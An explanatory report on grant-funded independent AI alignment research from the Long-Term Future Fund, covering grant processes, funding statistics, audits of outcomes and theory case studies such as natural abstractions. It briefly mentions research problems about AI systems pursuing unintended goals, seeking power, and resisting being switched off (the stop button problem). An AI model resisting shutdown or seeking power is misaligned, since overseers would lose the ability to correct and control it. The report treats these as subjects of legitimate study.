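# What grant-funded independent alignment researchers have produced, 2018 to 2026

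## Who independent alignment researchers are and how they are paid

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing in the goals line by line, so a system can learn tendencies that scored well in training but differ from what the developers intended. Joshua Clymer used a $1,500 grant for computing time to test a small version of this gap. He studied whether reward models, the networks that grade another model's answers during training, learn to judge how well an answer follows instructions. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024*, which covers grants from that period, that the models tended instead to favour text that resembled the internet, and that training on easy tasks did not carry over to hard ones. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation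 since renamed Coefficient Giving, worries about the same failure in far more capable systems, which might "pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process".

Many alignment researchers draw a salary from an AI company, a university, a government institute or a research nonprofit. In this report, an independent researcher is someone who does alignment research on a grant made to them personally, without such a salary. The grant is usually a stipend that covers living costs for a fixed period, mostly three to twelve months. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists many of these grants. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months' work on the internal circuits of decision transformers, a type of neural network that learns to choose actions. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months' work on formal approaches to alignment. Neither grant came with health insurance,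 an office or administrative support.

Both grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which used donations to make mostly small grants to projects meant to reduce catastrophic risks, especially from AI. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the ways of giving that do the most good. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and the fund's closure, which was announced in August 2026. Some of that money went to pandemic research, forecasting and local meetups, so the total doesn't show how many independent alignment researchers there were.

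MATS is a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. In 2022 a term lasted eight weeks. Participants often want to continue their projects afterwards, and funded time to do so is called an extension. In 2023 the large number of applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for extensions contributed to a cash shortage, according to a fundraising post quoted in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023).

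Much independent work first appears on two websites. LessWrong is a public discussion site whose users have long written about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower companion site for technical alignment posts, which also appear on LessWrong. Readers comment and vote, but no journal or conference reviews a post before it goes up. Many LTFF grantees published on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the site, also helped choose grantees as one of the LTFF's fund managers.

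### Cases on the border

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) awarded Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) explains that British universities had little money for foreign doctoral students after Brexit, so he did not qualify for most other funding. The grant went to him personally, but it paid for work inside a university, with a supervisor and a research group. Doctoral students therefore count here as institutional researchers, whoever pays them.

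A researcher can do institutional work in one part of a career and independent work in another. In 2022 Alexander Turner received $31,500 to supplement an institutional research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university laboratory at Berkeley. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for him to spend a year on his own research programme, which is clearly independent research.

MATS extensions count as independent when a personal grant pays for them, but they are borderline cases because the mentor usually stays involved. Good work from an extension is therefore evidence about grants and mentoring together. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, for example, received $32,000 for a four-month extension in London with two mentors. One of them, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, was himself on a twelve-month LTFF stipend of $120,000.

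Grantees can also work in a team and still be independent. Four MATS participants, Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, shared $167,480 to continue a joint project for six months without an employer. Sometimes an existing organisation administers a grant without making the grantees its staff. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, did this with $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn forum posts into academic papers.

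Founders stop counting as independent when their organisation starts to employ people, including themselves. Jessica Rumbelow's $195,000 grant, a year of seed funding for a new interpretability research organisation, is a borderline case. Vanessa Kosoy is also hard to classify, because the LTFF gave her $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, paid the other half. She counts as independent for the half that the grant covered, though her theorems can't be divided between the two funders.

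### One grant from application to report

Adam Shimi finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and applied to the LTFF for a year's support to move into alignment research. The fund gave him $60,000 in the round it paid out in April 2021. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed the application, published his reasons for the decision.

According to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the application form takes less than an hour, and applicants can request $1,000 to $500,000. Shimi had to apply in one of three fixed rounds a year, but from mid-2021 anyone could apply at any time. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund from 2021 to 2023, made this change and defends it in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* (2023). She believes it brought in projects that other funders never saw.

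Managers reject some applications immediately and assign each of the rest to one manager, called the principal investigator. These managers had other jobs. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, and she estimates that managers generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week. This was partly deliberate. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argues that people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations have better judgment about such work than full-time grantmakers. It also left little time for each application. In the thread that Zhang opened, one manager put the fund's total staff at about 1.5 full-time posts. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that comes to roughly three and a half hours per application, including fundraising and correspondence.

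Gleave had read Shimi's posts on the Alignment Forum and especially liked a literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He wrote that he applies a fairly high bar to long independent projects because it is hard to be productive in isolation. But Shimi had research experience from his doctorate, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, was already mentoring him informally for about an hour a week. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation and had struggled to find one during the pandemic. However, his earlier papers, on distributed computing, had six citations in total, and Gleave admitted that he did not know the field well enough to judge them himself.

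Much of this is about the applicant and little is about the research plan, which seems typical. Linchuan Zhang, another LTFF manager, writes in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that when he rejects an application he has seriously considered, it is usually because he doubts whether the person suits the project.

Hubinger was a guest manager of the fund in that round, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion of Shimi's grant. Recusal deals with a conflict this clear, but it does less about a wider problem that a former manager raised in a comment on Bergal's post. The former manager wrote that the fund moved money mainly within existing social circles, under little supervision, and gave this as a reason for not returning.

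The managers then vote. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes the system as it stood in August 2023. The principal investigator scores the application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund pays if the average exceeds a minimum called the funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and then 2.9. Managers score carefully only near the bar, because they want to know whether a grant clears it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which funded projects they thought best.

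The average could also be based on very few opinions. In its spring 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) combined independent votes with group discussion. In Shimi's round, five of the six managers scored John Wentworth's application, and four gave it the maximum score. By 2023, Bergal writes, a single manager assessed most applications and she gave a second review.

When managers disagree, the fund leans towards making a grant if one is very enthusiastic and the others are neutral. This follows the principle of hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will fail because a few large successes should make up for the failures. EA Funds expects the same of the LTFF's successor and warns donors that most of its grants will return little or nothing.

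Approved applications then go through legal checks and paperwork. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund run by LTFF managers, reviewers with other expertise look for problems such as breaches of charity law. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* reports that almost every approved application passes.

Managers decide the size of the stipend separately. By 2023 they commonly started from about 70% of what the applicant could earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to live. They paid the requested amount if it was close to that figure and considered changing it if it was far off. Bergal and colleagues note that managers were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

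The last step is a public report. The report on Shimi's grant gave his name, the amount, the case for the grant and Gleave's doubts. Bergal later stopped requiring managers to write these reports because they were overwhelmed with applications, and also let grantees decline public reporting altogether. The existing reports mostly describe what a manager hoped for when making the grant, and only some cover what the grantee delivered.

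### Why the record is hard to judge

The LTFF had no control group and picked people who already looked promising, so a grantee's later success may have had nothing to do with the grant. The fund's managers could only guess what would have happened without the money. Gleave thought its doctoral grants had mostly let students enter a programme earlier, without changing where they ended up. He also saw a bias in the opposite direction, because strong doctoral applicants can usually find money elsewhere, and so a small fund gets a disproportionate number of applicants whom other funders have already refused.

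A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly cleared the funding bar with those who narrowly missed it, since managers scored these applications most carefully. It would require the names and later careers of people the fund rejected. The fund's public descriptions of near misses are hypothetical or anonymised, so outsiders cannot trace the applicants.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. Over the next eleven months 13 more did the same, and another 25 were listed only as "anonymous". There is no particular reason to think these projects went worse than the others, and Zhang suspects that some grantees ask for anonymity only because a public funding source is a nuisance. But outsiders cannot check how these projects went, and any count of grantees' output leaves out whatever these people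 produced.

Opinions of a grant can also change within months. Zhang felt shaky when he first recommended $200,000 for the founders of Manifold, a forecasting platform. By March 2022 he felt very good about it, and by June 2023 he was "more confused" about its value. The value of theoretical alignment work takes longer to judge than that of a website, and fewer people can assess it. When Habryka evaluated Kosoy's grant, he had engaged little with her mathematics and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references. He guessed that the main benefit would be to expose mistaken assumptions so that other researchers could avoid them, which a citation count would hardly reflect.

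Successes are easier to find than failures, because a good paper circulates under its authors' names, while a stipend that led nowhere may leave only a line in a table with a name, a purpose and a sum. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they describe at length are probably unrepresentative of the average one. Experts also sometimes disagree about how valuable the successes are. The same report praises work by LTFF grantees on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. A senior figure in the field who saw a draft objected strongly that similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang included the objection and wrote that he lacked the technical expertise to settle the matter.

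## What the grant records show

The LTFF published most of its grants with the recipient's name, the amount and a line or two on the purpose. These records show how much the fund granted and, more roughly, what kinds of work it paid for.

| Period | Grants | Total | Mean grant | Applications | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 21 | $875,150 | $41,700 | – | – |
| August 2019 round | 13 | $415,697 | $32,000 | – | – |
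| 2020 | 34 | about $1.3M | $38,000 | 211 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 | about $9.1M | $35,000 | 878 | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | about 132 | about $5.1M | $38,000 | – | – |
| All years, 2017 to 2026 | over 820 | just under $35M | $42,000 | – | – |

The 2019 figures come from EA Funds' *April 2019* and *August 2019* (both 2019). The 2020 and 2022–23 figures come from Asya Bergal's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, and the overall total comes from EA Funds. The 2023–24 row is the sum of the grants that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list and the total they give for grants they kept off the list.

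Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, the number of grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rose nearly eightfold, while the mean grant fell slightly. Applications only quadrupled, so the fund was also accepting a larger share of them. Some of the extra applications came after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had backed another large funder of such projects. Bergal and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

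The fund's grantmaking then shrank. In the sixteen months to April 2023, it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about twenty grants and $760,000 a month. Over the next eleven months, it averaged about twelve grants and $460,000 a month, as it ran short of cash and raised its standards for funding.

The 2019 rounds were small enough that a single event could distort them. Early in the year the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after applications for the first round had closed, and it reopened them for two weeks. In that round it also gave $250,000 to three organisations. The other 18 grants averaged about $35,000, close to the later figure. The mean for all years is higher than the mean for most periods in the table, which implies that grants outside those periods averaged roughly $50,000.

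### Why the acceptance rates differ

Bergal and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023 counting desk rejections, and 50.0% excluding them. A desk rejection is a refusal at first glance, for instance because the project has nothing to do with the fund's purpose. Bergal's totals for nearly the same period, 263 grants from 878 applications, give a rate of 30%.

Desk rejections can't explain the gap between 30% and 37.4%. With 327 grants, a rate of 37.4% implies about 870 applications, but the same document gives an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the sixteen months. The published rates probably count only applications that were accepted or rejected, leaving out those that were withdrawn, went to other funders, or were still waiting for an answer.

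The 30% figure is the best comparison for the 16% in 2020, because both divide grants by all applications received. The fund had more money in 2022, and its managers used a lower bar for most of that year, so the rise doesn't show that applicants had improved. Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28% of the grants made before the bar went up would not have met the new one. These rates all cover applicants in biosecurity, forecasting and community building as well as alignment researchers.

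### What the fund paid for in 2023–24

The best evidence on the mix of work is the 122-entry grant table in Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report. Ten entries are dated April 2024, just after the period the report covers, and one is undated. The count below includes all 122 entries but leaves out seven grants the report describes at length above the table.

An award counts as independent alignment work if its entry shows that it pays a person, directly or through an organisation, to do technical alignment research or prepare for it. Grants for university degrees do not count because students are institutional researchers. Grants to organisations and grants for AI policy, forecasting, biosecurity, events or outreach do not count either. Each award goes under the first purpose listed in its entry, so a stipend to learn new skills and then work on an interpretability project counts as study.

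Under this rule 72 awards qualify. They received $2.73 million of the $4.63 million in the table, or 59%.

| Kind of work | Awards | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and concepts | 10 | $456,000 | John Wentworth, $200,000 for a year on natural abstractions |
| Interpretability | 24 | $833,000 | Hoagy Cunningham, $35,923 to draft a paper on sparse coding and continue the research |
| Other experiments | 16 | $569,000 | Arjun Panickssery, $34,100 to study self-recognition in language models |
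| Tools | 3 | $352,000 | Bryce Meyer, $50,000 for open-source interpretability software |
| Study or career change | 15 | $396,000 | Nathaniel Monson, $70,000 for six months' study |
| Kind unclear | 4 | $128,000 | David Udell, $80,000 for a year of technical alignment research |
| All | 72 | $2,734,000 | |

The median award was about $32,000. Interpretability was the largest group, and most of it was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. The coding rule understates its share because it counts five grants for people learning interpretability as study grants, and two grants for interpretability software as tools grants. Including these, interpretability accounts for 31 of the 72 awards and just over half of the money. By the time the report came out, the fund had decided to be stricter with interpretability applications, because other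 funders and employers now supported the subject.

Two of the other totals depend heavily on single grants. Wentworth received 44% of the money for theory. He studies natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. An anonymous grant of $275,000 for an interpretability research platform makes up most of the money for tools. Tools received the fewest awards, and without this grant they would also have received the least money.

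Sixteen of the 72 entries connect the work to MATS, usually as an extension of a project that began there, so more than a fifth of this independent work has ties to an organised programme.

The count of 72 awards depends on how they are classified, and the plausible range is about 64 to 80. Eight of the 72 are doubtful. For example, Zachary Furman's stipend supported him within a research group at the University of Melbourne, and Shoshannah Tekofsky's $90,000 paid for experiments on collective human intelligence, which she hoped would speed up alignment research. A looser reading could add eight awards, five for degrees and three with purposes too vague to classify. The ranking of the categories is less certain than the total, because many projects combine theory, experiments and interpretability.

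### Comparison with 2019 and with later years

Under the same rule, only seven of the 34 grants in the two 2019 rounds were for independent alignment work. They totaled $163,000, or 13% of the money. Four were for theory and three for study, and none was for interpretability, other experiments or tools. Counting two doctoral students with theoretical projects, Alexander Turner and Alexander Siegenfeld, would bring the number to nine. The rest of the money went to projects such as forecasting platforms, a biosecurity summit, fiction about existential risk and productivity coaching.

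One fund manager, Alex Zhu, recommended all four theory grants. Nikhil Kunapuli received $30,000 to study how ecosystems survive mutations and look for lessons about safe exploration. David Girardo received the same amount to study how a mind represents hierarchies of abstractions, drawing on category theory and neuroscience. Anand Srinivasan, who had earlier founded a software company with Zhu, wanted to prove claims about what an AI system can and cannot represent internally. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel worked on self-reference, using type theory and category theory. In rounds this small, one manager's interests and acquaintances could decide how much theory the fund supported.

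The mix also depended on who applied. Oliver Habryka wrote in the August 2019 report that he could mostly choose only from the pool of applicants. He often backed a project because it was one of the few of its kind, even though it fell short of what he wanted. By 2023 MATS, which did not exist in 2019, was training people who applied with projects already under way. The shift from theory to interpretability is therefore partly a change in the applicants, and the records don't show how much came from a change in the managers' taste.

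Applying the 2019 share (13%) and the 2023–24 share (59%) to the fund's lifetime total of just under $35 million gives a crude estimate of $4 million to $21 million for independent alignment work. The upper half of that range is more likely, because the fund spent more than half its money after the start of 2022.

The *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that EA Funds' four funds made between 2017 and 2025. Its entries would allow a similar count for 2025, but they end before the last year of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In its closing statement, the LTFF said it had become mostly focused on AI risk over the previous few years. That includes policy and field-building as well as alignment research, so it doesn't show how much went to independent researchers. The fund's lead also wrote there that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally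 complex. Many of these took a disproportionate amount of time, and he had gradually adjusted what he was willing to consider. This may have reduced the share that went to independent researchers, but he gave no numbers.

### Gaps in the records

Zhang and colleagues report totals of $790,251 for the 25 anonymous grants and $529,819 for the 13 unpublished ones. The first total doesn't match the report's own entries for the anonymous grants, 24 in the table and one above it. Those add up to $1,008,613, or about $882,000 without the one from April 2024. Going by the entries, anonymous and unpublished grants together made up 28% of the money.

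Eight of the 72 awards for independent alignment work were anonymous, and they accounted for a fifth of that group's money. The purposes of the 13 unpublished grants are unknown. If all of them paid for independent alignment research, the count would rise from 72 to 85.

The purpose entries are another weak point, because grantees usually wrote them when they applied. Michael Parker's entry, for $40,000, reads only "Project support", and Hannah Erlebach's breaks off mid-phrase. Even a clear entry can mislead: Logan Smith's highlighted grant was officially for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but Zhang describes the resulting work as sparse autoencoder research, which belongs under interpretability. Some of the 72 awards are probably in the wrong category for the same reason.

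The number of awards also differs from the number of people funded. Bilal Chughtai, Sviatoslav Chalnev, Thomas Kwa and Aidan Ewart each appear twice among the 72 awards, and one anonymous award paid two people. Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years, so a table covering one year shows only part of what the fund gave him. Four short grants like his can look like separate small bets, although the fund had in effect employed him for two years.

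For the 72 awards in the table, the report gives the plan and the amount but not the results. Zhang and colleagues describe what came of five of the seven grants above the table, and only three of those five were for independent alignment research: Smith's, Joshua Clymer's, and the one to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid. EA Funds says that the LTFF's successor will publish regular reports that break down grants by area and size, assess their impact, and include private grants in the totals. It expects to publish the first before the end of 2026.

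## What audits of past grants found

No published audit covers independent alignment researchers as a group. The closest is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which reviewed 23 Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Nuño Sempere was exploring how outsiders could evaluate projects in the effective altruism movement, and he was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done such a review.

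### Sempere's results

For each grantee, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He then judged whether the grantee had achieved the purpose the fund had stated for the grant, or something similarly valuable after a change of plan. He contacted few grantees, partly to save effort and partly to learn how much an outsider could find out alone. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

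| Sempere's rating | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Short of what was hoped | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to rate | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All grants | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, but they received 41% of the money. The gap comes from six grants about which there was very little information. Those six averaged about $48,000, while the other 17 averaged about $30,000. Among the 17, successful and unsuccessful grants were about the same size.

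Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than either figure, and didn't show how he got it. He may have included five more grants, worth $195,000, that he had declined to rate because of a perceived conflict of interest. People had told him things about some projects without expecting him to evaluate them later. With those five included, 11 of 28 grants (39%) succeeded, and those 11 received 33% of the money. But this calculation counts the five unrated grants as unsuccessful.

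Even among the 23 grants, the success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%, depending on how many of the six grants with little information succeeded. Excluding those six, it was 65%.

Sempere found the 30 to 40% success rate disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Some readers suspected that a fund with so many successes wasn't taking enough. His categories can't settle this, because they compare each grant with what the fund hoped for, not with the other grants. One reader pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the value, and Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories. For a fund that expects a few large successes to make up for its other grants, the size of the best results matters more than the share of grants that went to plan.

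### What the audit implies for independent researchers

The audit covers all the fund's grants from those rounds, and neither of the two Sempere describes publicly was for research. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone into research. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, relying largely on Matyuhin's own account of how the centre had done.

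The two 2019 rounds included only seven grants for independent alignment work, so at most seven of the April 2019 grants in the audit can be of this kind. Sempere published no separate figures for them, but he told a reader that individuals pursuing research directions had mostly done visibly well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans. He cautioned that he might have judged the plans vague because the projects had failed, a risk in most retrospective reviews.

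Sempere's clearest finding was that grantees seemed to perform significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. A colleague who read the full version agreed, and distinguished people who had already produced something valuable from people who merely seemed prestigious. Sempere thought the finding suggested a model in which people start a project unpaid, show that they can do it and get a grant later. He noted that this model has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

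This finding provides little evidence about newcomers, because the sample contained only one grant for learning new skills. By 2023–24, such grants made up 15 of the 72 awards for independent alignment work. They should be among the easiest to assess, since an evaluator can check after a few years whether the person works in the field.

### Output that nobody sees

When Sempere found nothing online about a grantee, he was at first inclined to assume the project had failed. After following up some of these cases, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. His ratings therefore partly measure how visible a grantee was. An alignment researcher who shares notes privately with a few colleagues is harder to rate than one who posts regularly on LessWrong, and might end up among the unknowns.

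The opposite error is survivorship bias. Anyone who looks up the early grants of today's well-known researchers will find mostly successes. Some people have written about their unfinished projects, but they are also self-selected.

Which LTFF grants look best depends a lot on who is choosing. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, Asya Bergal named seven public grantees that stood out to her as "great". They were Miles, the forecasting platform Manifold, a podcast about AI risk research, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, the university researcher David Krueger, the MATS programme and Vanessa Kosoy. Only Kosoy was an independent alignment researcher, and MIRI paid half of her stipend. The list is only weak evidence against funding independent research, because Bergal was giving examples and Kosoy's kind of theory takes a long time to judge. It also couldn't include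 private grants, which made up 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023.

Sempere kept his individual ratings private. He expected some grantees to find them unwelcome, unfair or stressful, and he thought most of those who failed had taken a reasonable risk in good faith. The ratings were also speculative, and a mistaken one could do disproportionate harm to a private individual. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. Because the ratings are private, outsiders can't check his judgments or tally the results for alignment researchers.

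### What the fund knew

The LTFF had better information than Sempere. *Review of past grants*, a post by an outside critic, discussed $100,000 that the fund gave a company in July 2022 for a video game meant to explain the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. LTFF staff described the fund's follow-up in a discussion of the post. The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money, and said he probably wouldn't make the grant again.

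Grantees sent the fund a progress report every six months, and managers consulted these reports when someone applied again. The fund had not paid the game's developer in stages, and a staff member was nervous about reclaiming money for poor progress unless both sides had defined good progress in advance. The critic also mentioned independent researchers whose grants had led to no published papers, but did not list them. Judging researchers by published papers would be harsh on those who publish mainly on forums, even with a list. A staff member asked for the critic's records to compare them with the internal reports.

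The fund never published such a comparison itself. One participant in the discussion had studied EA Funds in 2022 and found that it had raised roughly $50 million without publishing any assessment of completed grants. When someone pointed to Sempere's audit, this participant replied that two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the overall picture. EA Funds had commissioned some retrospective evaluation, but a staff member wrote that the organization was unhappy with the results. Staff also said that informal internal checks suggested grants for learning new skills were often useful, and promised to publish something more rigorous. The Long-Term Future Fund's closing statement in August 2026 contains no outcome figures and describes the track record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgment.

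A serious audit would have cost little compared with the grants. A commenter suggested setting aside 2% of grant money, and estimated that $60,000 would pay a competent outsider for four to six months to review three years of grants at $1 million a year. Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF's payments at $12.16 million over sixteen months, and 2% of that is about $243,000. But managers who were already behind on applications would have had to find an auditor and help that person interpret the reports.

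AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers work on projects under research leads, has also tried to track its alumni. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, one alumnus recalled that their team's first follow-up grant was $125,000, with more to follow, and the organisers counted four alumni at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. These are anecdotes from people who did well enough to want to share them. The organisers also asked for bad experiences and hoped that a survey by the consultancy Arb Research would give a fuller picture.

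Oliver Habryka was wary of using such results to decide on new grants. He still thought well of the LTFF's early support for the camp, but recommended against funding a later edition because he considered its research leads markedly weaker. To him, Arb's approach seemed to rely too much on past camps' results. The same problem limits any audit of grants to individuals, because a good result in 2019 is weak evidence about applicants in 2023 if the people and their plans are different.

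### Outside evaluations of the fund

*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, by Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assesses the LTFF and five other organisations that make grants or recommend charities, but not the LTFF's grantees. Giving What We Can's researchers recommended the LTFF and allocated it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. They thought the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money, and they knew of no clearly better option. They also wanted managers to record better and more varied reasons for their grants and to answer applicants faster.

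None of these findings concerns what grantees produced. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, which is too little to follow up hundreds of projects. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), a parallel evaluation of a similar fund, explains why grants like these are hard to assess. Experts often disagree about whether a grant did any good, evaluators get little direct feedback on results, and much of the work is too new to have a track record. Townsend also disclosed that Giving What We Can and the fund he was assessing belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. The LTFF also belonged to it.

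GWWC never updated its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covers three other programmes, and *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists the LTFF as one of the next priorities, but the fund closed before GWWC re-evaluated it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has new managers and a somewhat different scope, so in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* GWWC declined to apply its 2023 conclusion to the new fund. GWWC approached eight candidates for evaluation in 2026, and only a nuclear weapons policy fund was ready.

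Giving What We Can intends to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. By then the fund will have been making grants for only a few months, and many stipends last longer than that, so few grantees will have finished. The evaluators will again have to judge mainly how the fund's managers choose grants.

### Adverse selection

Adverse selection happens when weak projects are more likely to reach a funder because better-informed funders have already turned them down. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Linchuan Zhang warned new donors that if they hear of a fairly well-known project that the LTFF hasn't funded, there is a good chance that another funder has privately rejected it. Funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a project, because those reasons may involve confidential information and public criticism could discourage other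 people from applying.

Two of Zhang's anonymised examples concern people the fund had already paid for research. One applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. Other past grantees had delivered work that the managers considered mediocre. Zhang thought this might be the most common reason for rejection on his list. The managers knew of disappointing research grants that outsiders could not identify. Zhang changed some details and merged some cases, so his examples don't show how common these disappointments were.

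He also included a case in which his own caution was mistaken. He had minor worries about an applicant's history, but another funder paid for the project before he could investigate, apparently without making the same checks. He later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

Adverse selection makes it hard to compare success rates between funds. A fund whose applicants have mostly been rejected by other funders will have more failures, even if its managers choose just as well. Adam Gleave had suspected that the LTFF was in this position with doctoral students. Without knowing who else had rejected a fund's applicants, nobody can say whether Sempere's 48% was a good result.

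Some funders thought it was more important not to miss a great project than to avoid weak ones. A respondent from Manifund, a regranting platform, estimated that the platform had checked with the LTFF or a similar fund on only two of its first twenty or so grants. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that a bad grant, unlike a bad investment, can do harm beyond the money lost, for example by paying a combative person to speak for the field.

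The Manifund respondent answered with a hypothetical set of 100 projects. If one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them produces a net gain of 600. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000, and careful screening matters much more. He thought the best projects did far more good than the worst did harm, but he had no data on real grants. Sempere's audit doesn't provide that data either, because its lowest category is "not successful" and it has no category for projects that made things worse.

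## Case studies in theory: natural abstractions, power-seeking and reward misspecification

Judging theoretical work means checking whether the proofs hold, whether their assumptions fit real AI systems, and whether anyone can use the results. The LTFF funded three bodies of theory with enough mathematics to examine this way. John Wentworth studies when different minds will share concepts. Alexander Turner worked out when an agent does better by gaining power. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas studied how errors in a reward signal can spoil training.

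### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most systems, only a small summary of the details matters far away from the system, and that these summaries are the concepts people normally use. He also expects many kinds of mind to learn approximately the same summaries. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes both claims from his project announcement. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the idea with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon washes out their effects. It does need to track the cat's position and direction, which have lasting effects, and so would an animal with quite different goals.

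If the hypothesis is true, a trained AI system may already contain concepts close to ours, and developers could look for them inside it. Wentworth had argued in an earlier post that this gave a real chance of getting alignment "by default". Evan Hubinger, who assessed his 2021 application, called that post his favourite of Wentworth's, but wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he did not expect the new project to change his mind much about how likely alignment by default was. He would have supported Wentworth even without being excited by the project, because he wanted to give researchers with a good record "a sort of tenure". He also relied on two theorists at MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who were very positive about the work.

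The fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. He planned to simulate physical systems, check whether small summaries predicted their behaviour, compare those summaries with human concepts, and see whether trained networks used them too.

#### What a natural latent is

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, as a doctor might use an infection to explain a fever and a cough. Take a model with two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

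- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

Interesting cases rarely meet both conditions exactly, so the theorems allow for a small error in each.

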